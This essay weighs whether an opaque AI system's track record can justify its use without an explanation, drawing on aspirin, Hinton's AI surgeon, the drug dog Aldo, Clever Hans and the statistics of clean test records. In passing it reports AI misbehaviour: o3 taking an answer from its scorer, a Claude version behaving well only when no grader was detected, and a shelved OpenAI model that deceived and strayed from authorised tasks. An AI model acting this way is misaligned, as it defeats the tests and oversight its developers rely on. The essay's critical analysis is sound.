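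Automatic monitors could catch some violations without explaining them, and developers can restrict what an agent can access. The update that banned cruelty to Claude also added controls for cases where Claude takes physical actions autonomously. These measures work best against anticipated dangers. OpenAI argues that AI laboratories should have to report publicly how much AI is speeding up their research. Outsiders would then know how much work companies are handing over to agents, but not why an agent did what it did.

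The case for explaining AI systems holds whether or not they have moral autonomy. If a system has none, its developer is responsible for its actions and needs to know why it took them. If it has some, it may have aims that nobody gave it, and its developer would need to know what those aims are before leaving it to work alone.

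## When is a good record enough without an explanation?

Altman's answer in Geneva relied partly on the track record of OpenAI's systems, which has nothing to do with the brain. People rely on many things because they have worked so far, often long before anyone knows why they work. If that is reasonable, a company might be entitled to release a model it can't explain, regardless of how well we understand brains.

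### Medicines that worked before anyone knew how

The philosopher Alex John London defended this view in 2019 against people who wanted doctors to avoid opaque AI even if it was more accurate. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane worked out, in 1971, how it relieves pain. Da Silva's defence of medical AI relies on similar examples. London traces the idea to Aristotle, who noticed that people with experience and no theory often get better results than people with only a theory. Someone who knows that chicken is healthy will feed a sick person better than someone who knows that lean meat is healthy but not which meats are lean.

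Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will stand because they understand the forces and materials involved. London thinks critics of AI wrongly expect the same kind of explanation in medicine. Researchers usually have a theory of why a new drug should work, yet about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

A convincing explanation can even do harm. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, because they believed that taking out as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that less drastic surgery worked as well. London concludes that testing matters more than explaining, and calls a blanket preference for simpler AI models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that it benefits patients enough to make up for the lost accuracy.

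London says developers should test a system on data from varied places, compare it with ordinary care in trials that measure patients' health, and keep checking it afterwards. Regulators should allow it only for the tasks it has passed. London applies this to the model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk. The model correctly predicted who would die under the usual care, which for those patients meant intensive care. It would have been dangerous only if a hospital had used it for a different task, deciding who could safely go without that care.

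That is a fair defence of the model. But the researchers knew about the danger because they had found the asthma rule in a simpler, readable model trained on the same patient data. London could reply that anyone who thought carefully about the data would have foreseen the problem. That may be right, but the problem is much easier to see once somebody has pointed to asthma.

Aspirin also shows that a long record can miss a serious harm. It had been on sale for about eighty years when researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. They found the link by comparing children who fell ill with children who didn't, without knowing how aspirin might cause the illness. So better records solved the problem, as London would expect. But until then, millions of satisfied users had given parents a false sense of safety.

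### Hinton's surgeon

In a tweet of February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton imagined a cancer patient choosing between an AI surgeon that can't explain how it works but cures 90 per cent of patients and a human surgeon who cures 80 per cent. He asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?" *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average*, a blog essay on medical evidence, quotes and criticises the tweet. Hinton has also pointed out that people can read a handwritten number without being able to say how they recognised it, according to the University of Toronto's *A recipe to save lives*.

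If the two cure rates are all you know, the AI is the better choice. Among 1,000 patients it would cure 100 more, and a ban would leave those people uncured for the sake of an explanation that many of them would never have asked for.

The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied that we should talk about the other 10 per cent. Suppose the developers had trained the AI surgeon mostly on data from white men, and it did worse for everyone else. These invented figures show how an average can hide this:

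| Patients | Number | Cured by the AI | Cured by the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well represented in the training data | 800 | 760 (95%) | 640 (80%) |
| Poorly represented | 200 | 140 (70%) | 160 (80%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 (90%) | 800 (80%) |

A patient from the smaller group should choose the human. A hospital could discover this by keeping separate records for each group, so Crawford is in effect asking for a more detailed record.

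The surgeons might also fail for unrelated reasons. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* gives the example of an AI that fails only on the 10 per cent of tumours that are least typical, and a human who has trouble with small ones. Say the human fails on the smallest 20 per cent. If a tumour's size has nothing to do with how typical it is, only 2 per cent of tumours are both small and atypical (0.1 × 0.2). A hospital that sent the atypical tumours to the human and the rest to the AI would cure 98 per cent of patients, without an explanation from either surgeon.

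The hospital would have to know which tumours each surgeon fails on, which is easier to find out for the AI. "The human surgeon" stands for many surgical teams, some of which may cure more than 90 per cent of patients. Each team has its own weaknesses and too few failures for anyone to learn much from them. The AI surgeon is the same in every operation, so all its failures can go into one large sample.

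Hinton also treats the cure rate as known in his question. In practice, someone has to estimate it from earlier patients, and whether it will hold at another hospital depends on what produced it.

### Aldo and the door handle

American judges have had to decide how good a record must be for a drug-detection dog, which is also a black box. In 2006 a Florida police officer, William Wheetley, stopped Clayton Harris's truck for an expired licence plate. Harris was shaking and refused to let Wheetley search the truck. Wheetley fetched Aldo, a German shepherd trained to detect five kinds of drug, and Aldo signalled at the driver's door handle. Wheetley found none of the five drugs, but found 200 loose pseudoephedrine pills, 8,000 matches and other ingredients for making methamphetamine. While Harris was on bail, Wheetley stopped him again. Aldo signalled at the same handle, and this time Wheetley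 found nothing of interest.

The Florida Supreme Court ruled that the police needed records of how Aldo, a drug-detection dog, had performed in the field, including how often he had signalled when officers found no drugs. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Nobody asked for an explanation of how Aldo's brain recognises a smell. Justice Elena Kagan's opinion (reproduced on FindLaw) explains why controlled tests are usually better evidence than field records. If a dog fails to signal at a car with drugs in it, the police normally don't search the car and never learn of the mistake. If a dog signals at a car and they find nothing, it may have smelled drugs that were there earlier. Harris, the driver in this case, regularly used methamphetamine and could have left the smell on the door handle. In a controlled test, the trainers know where the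 drugs are, so they can tell when the dog is wrong.

Aldo had completed a 120-hour course, and he and Wheetley had taken a 40-hour refresher together. They trained four hours a week, and the training logs showed that Aldo always found the hidden drugs. The court held that this was enough, since Harris hadn't challenged the training at his original hearing.

The same reasoning favours controlled tests of AI, because the field records of an AI system can have similar gaps. But the court accepted Aldo's record for a limited purpose. His signal only had to make it reasonably likely that a search would find evidence of a crime, and the search would then show whether there was any. Defendants must also have a chance to dispute a dog's training, its test results or a particular signal. That chance may not help them much if nobody agrees on what a proper test is. The UNC School of Government's *Alert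 by a Trained or Certified Drug Dog Normally Provides Probable Cause* notes that the training and testing of drug dogs is not standardised.

A drug-detection dog that does well in tests may still be wrong most of the time when it signals. Suppose a dog signals at 95 per cent of cars that contain drugs and 5 per cent of cars that don't. If 20 cars in 1,000 contain drugs, it will signal at 19 of them and at 49 of the other 980, so only 28 per cent of its signals will be right. The police don't usually choose cars at random, which improves the odds, but a judge can't tell from a test score alone how far to believe a signal.

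Harris's lawyers also questioned whether Aldo had done enough blind tests, in which the handler doesn't know where the drugs are. In the weekly exercises, Wheetley had hidden the drugs himself. The lawyers raised this objection too late for the court to consider.

### The horse that read its questioners

The case of a horse called Hans shows why blind tests matter. In Berlin in the early 1900s, a retired schoolteacher named Wilhelm von Osten showed visitors his horse, which seemed to do arithmetic. When someone asked for the sum of three and four, Hans would tap a hoof seven times and stop. He had an excellent record, and he could answer other people even when von Osten was away. In 1904 a commission of experts, including a circus manager and a zoo director, looked for tricks and found none.

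The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed one condition at a time. He showed Hans numbered cards, sometimes before the questioner had looked at the card and sometimes after. Hans was usually right when the questioner knew the number and rarely right otherwise. In another test, two people each whispered a number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans heard both, and he couldn't add them. Hans also failed when Pfungst stopped him from seeing the questioner.

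Pfungst next watched the questioners. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to look at the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and their heads rose a little, and he stopped. Pfungst tested this by making the same movements without asking anything, and he could start and stop the tapping. Even after discovering the cues, Pfungst couldn't control his body well enough to keep Hans from reading him, according to the IAABC Foundation's *How the Clever Hans Effect Leads to Errors in Canine Scent Detection*.

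In all his successful public demonstrations, Hans could see somebody who knew the answer, so a thousand more like them would have been no better as evidence that he could add. But Pfungst used only well-chosen tests of behaviour to explain Hans well enough to predict when the horse would fail. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to manage AI by testing its behaviour.

Detection dogs can have the same problem. In *Handler beliefs affect scent detection dog outcomes*, Lit, Schweitzer and Oberbauer (2011) had 18 dogs and their handlers search rooms in a church that contained no drugs or explosives. They told the handlers that pieces of red paper marked the scent in some rooms. According to Scientific American's *Handlers' Beliefs Can Influence Bomb Dog Alerts*, some rooms also contained hidden sausages as a decoy for the dogs. In 144 searches, the handlers reported 225 alerts, all false.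 The alerts tended to be where there was red paper, which meant something only to the handlers.

The study doesn't show whether the dogs were responding to their handlers or the handlers were reporting alerts that the dogs hadn't given. Either would be a problem for a driver. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* points out that handlers may also slow down near a place where they expect to find something, and that the dog can notice this. None of this shows that Aldo was wrong about Harris's truck. But if Wheetley knew where the drugs were in every exercise, that knowledge may partly explain Aldo's perfect score.

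In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) suggest that an operator can get to know an opaque AI system much as a skilled handler knows an animal, by learning the subtle signs that it is near the limit of what it can do. They write mainly about armed forces, and they advise commanders not to use an opaque system unless it would clearly improve matters. They also say that those who know little about a system should restrict where and for how long it operates. Familiarity probably helps, but the handlers in the church were experienced and knew their own dogs, and they still reported alerts where there was nothing to find.

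### Shortcuts in software

Computer scientists now call a system a "Clever Hans" if it gets the right answers for the wrong reasons. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues described an image classifier that was good at recognising photographs of horses. They used a method that highlights the parts of a picture that most affect the answer, and it marked the bottom corner. Many of the horse photographs came from one source and had its copyright tag there. When the researchers added the tag to a picture of a car, the classifier labelled it a horse. Ordinary testing hadn't revealed the problem because the test photographs came from the same collection and included the same tags.

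A similar fault can affect patients. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays often did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. The networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from, and pneumonia was much more common at some hospitals than at others, so a network could improve its score without getting better at recognizing signs of the disease.

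OpenAI's o3 did something even closer to what Hans did when it took an answer from the program scoring it. Anyone who looked only at the score would have thought o3 had written very fast code.

Language models are also difficult to test because they may detect the test. Qi and colleagues' version of Claude, for example, appeared well behaved when it detected no grader. Pfungst only had to hide the answer from the questioner, but someone testing a language model may also have to hide the test from the model, or look inside the model for signs that it has detected one.

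Even an incomplete explanation is useful here. Researchers discovered the horse classifier's fault without understanding the whole classifier. Once they knew that the corner of the picture mattered, they knew what to test next.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has passed n tests without a failure, and call its true failure rate p. If the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record, we set this chance to 5 per cent:

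(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

We can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tests passed without a failure | Failure rate is below about | Failures this would allow in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A system that passes 3,000 tests without a failure could still have a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000, since the 95% upper limit after n clean tests is roughly 3/n. That rate is good enough for recommending films, but it would be alarming for prescribing drugs to a million people if a failure could kill. A single failure in the tests would raise the limit to about 4.7/n.

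The calculation holds only if later cases resemble the tests. If Hans had answered 300 questions without a mistake, all from people who knew the answers, the formula would have put his failure rate below 1 per cent. That might have been right for such questioners, but it would have been far too low for those who didn't know the answers, and more tests of the same kind would not have revealed the error.

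The result also stops being valid if developers keep retraining a system until it passes. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If a company tried 20 independent models like this, the chance that at least one would pass is about 63 per cent. The company could then truthfully report a clean record for a model that is no better than the rest. It can avoid this by saving some tests for the end and using them only once.

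A new surgeon hasn't done 3,000 operations either, but we can infer a good deal about them from long experience with other surgeons. We may learn little about a new model from its predecessors. However, a developer can test a model on three million questions, far more than the number of trial operations anyone could give a surgeon.

### Getting a second opinion

Two equally accurate systems can differ in how well other people can catch their mistakes. Suppose that each doctor misdiagnoses 10 per cent of cases, independently of other doctors, while a model misdiagnoses only 5 per cent, but always the same 5 per cent. Someone who can get only one diagnosis is better off with the model's.

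Now suppose everyone gets a second opinion, and a further test settles any disagreement. A mistake then remains only if both opinions are wrong.

| Source of the two opinions | Cases still wrong |
|---|---|
| Two doctors | 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% |
| The same model, asked twice | 5% |
| A doctor and the model, if their mistakes are unrelated | 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% |

Among 1,000 patients, two doctors would leave 10 with the wrong diagnosis and the model would leave 50. The model's advantage has become a large disadvantage, although its accuracy hasn't changed. The model's mistakes would also fall on the same kind of patient every time, and going to another hospital wouldn't help them if it used the same model.

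Real doctors are less independent than this, because they learned from similar textbooks and find the same cases hard. If the second doctor were wrong in half the cases where the first was, 5 per cent of cases would still be wrong, which is no better than the model. A developer may also be able to correct a shared mistake in every copy of the model once someone finds it, whereas nobody can retrain every doctor overnight. A second opinion from another company's model might be more useful, though perhaps not by much if both models learned from the same data.

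The best result in the table comes from combining a doctor with the model, and a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, described by Buijsman, suggests that this can work. Screening normally uses two radiologists. Here, one radiologist and an AI system examined each scan separately, and patients went for further tests if either suspected cancer. This saved a good deal of work and improved cancer detection. The AI didn't have to explain anything, because its mistakes weren't final and the radiologist hadn't seen its answer first.

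### Is a justification enough?

Babic and colleagues argue that we can trust an unexplained model if it is both reliable and justifiable. They imagine a hospital that has too few kidneys and uses a model to rank patients. Fifty are healthy Black patients in their twenties, and fifty are white patients in their fifties who are in poor health. The model gives the white patients the first 50 places. Tom, who is Black, comes 57th. This order is hard to justify, and Tom can object to it without knowing how the model works.

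In another of their examples, though, a justification depends on an explanation. During a flu outbreak, a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first, then finds that it refuses Black patients four times as often as white ones. The policy may still be justified if the white patients really are sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness misses illness in Black patients. Babic and colleagues accept that the answer depends on why the difference arises. The hospital needs to know what is causing the difference, but it doesn't need to trace every calculation to find out.

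In *All you need is…. justification*, Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026) likewise argue that fairness, trust and people's ability to challenge decisions depend less on seeing how an algorithm works than on understanding why its decision is correct. That may be true of a decision someone has already made. But anyone who could add could have justified Hans's answers, such as that three plus four is seven, and this would not have helped them predict what he would do when nobody present knew the answer. Babic and colleagues would rightly say that Hans wasn't reliable, but he seemed reliable until somebody tested him properly.

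Buijsman objects to relying on the record because a model's accuracy isn't the same as the accuracy of the people who use it. In one experiment that Buijsman reviews, participants agreed with a model 81 per cent of the time when told it was 95 per cent accurate, and 75 per cent of the time when told it was 60 per cent accurate. So even people who know a system's record may hardly take it into account.

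People who rely on a good record may also fail to notice where it stops applying. In a 2023 study, 758 business consultants did two kinds of task, and some of the consultants had help from GPT-4. The help improved their performance by 40 per cent when they were inventing new products, but made their answers 23 per cent worse on a business problem for which the model lacked some of the context. GPT-4 users who had been briefly trained to use it did even worse on that problem than those who hadn't. Newer models may handle that problem easily, but people will still need to recognise the tasks on which those models fail.

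Explanations sometimes help with this, though the standard kinds usually make little difference. In an experiment with reasoning puzzles, a chatbot gave some participants only its answers and gave others explanations too. The participants who got only answers relied on the chatbot more, and they relied on it just as much after its answers got worse.

Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results after all this, its results are no reason to reject it. The person affected may still have a claim to an explanation, so Buijsman looks for roles in which an opaque system never has to supply one. One system for diagnosing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests which tests to run next, and doctors base the diagnosis on the test results. A health insurer has its AI approve claims that look sound and send the others to an employee, who judges them without seeing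 any AI advice. Anyone whose claim is rejected can therefore get reasons from the person who made the decision.

These arrangements are more convincing than a general rule for or against opaque AI because they limit the harm an unexplained mistake can do. They suit a system that does one narrow job. They are harder to apply to an agent that works alone for hours, because people would have to check so much of its work that using it would save them little effort.

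### How companies decide on releases now

AI companies decide whether to release a model largely by testing how it behaves. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

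This supports relying on behavioural tests. Because of them, OpenAI held back a release that would presumably have made money, and it didn't have to explain the deception first. But such evidence justifies holding a model back more easily than it justifies releasing one. If a model deceives its testers in 30 of 1,000 tests, the company knows that it deceives people. After 1,000 tests with no deception, the company knows only that the rate is probably below 0.3 per cent in similar situations, and nobody may have thought to test the situations that matter most.

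In October 2026 OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfactory explanation for some of its agents' misconduct. Engineers can train a model not to repeat misconduct they have seen, but they can't easily tell whether they have removed the cause or only changed how the model behaves in their tests. If companies were liable for the harm their AI systems cause regardless of what they knew, as a tiger's keeper is, they would have a reason to look for the cause.

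Pfungst could predict which questions Hans would get wrong without knowing what any neuron in the horse's brain was doing. Before releasing a model that will act without supervision, a developer should at least be able to predict which tasks it will get wrong.
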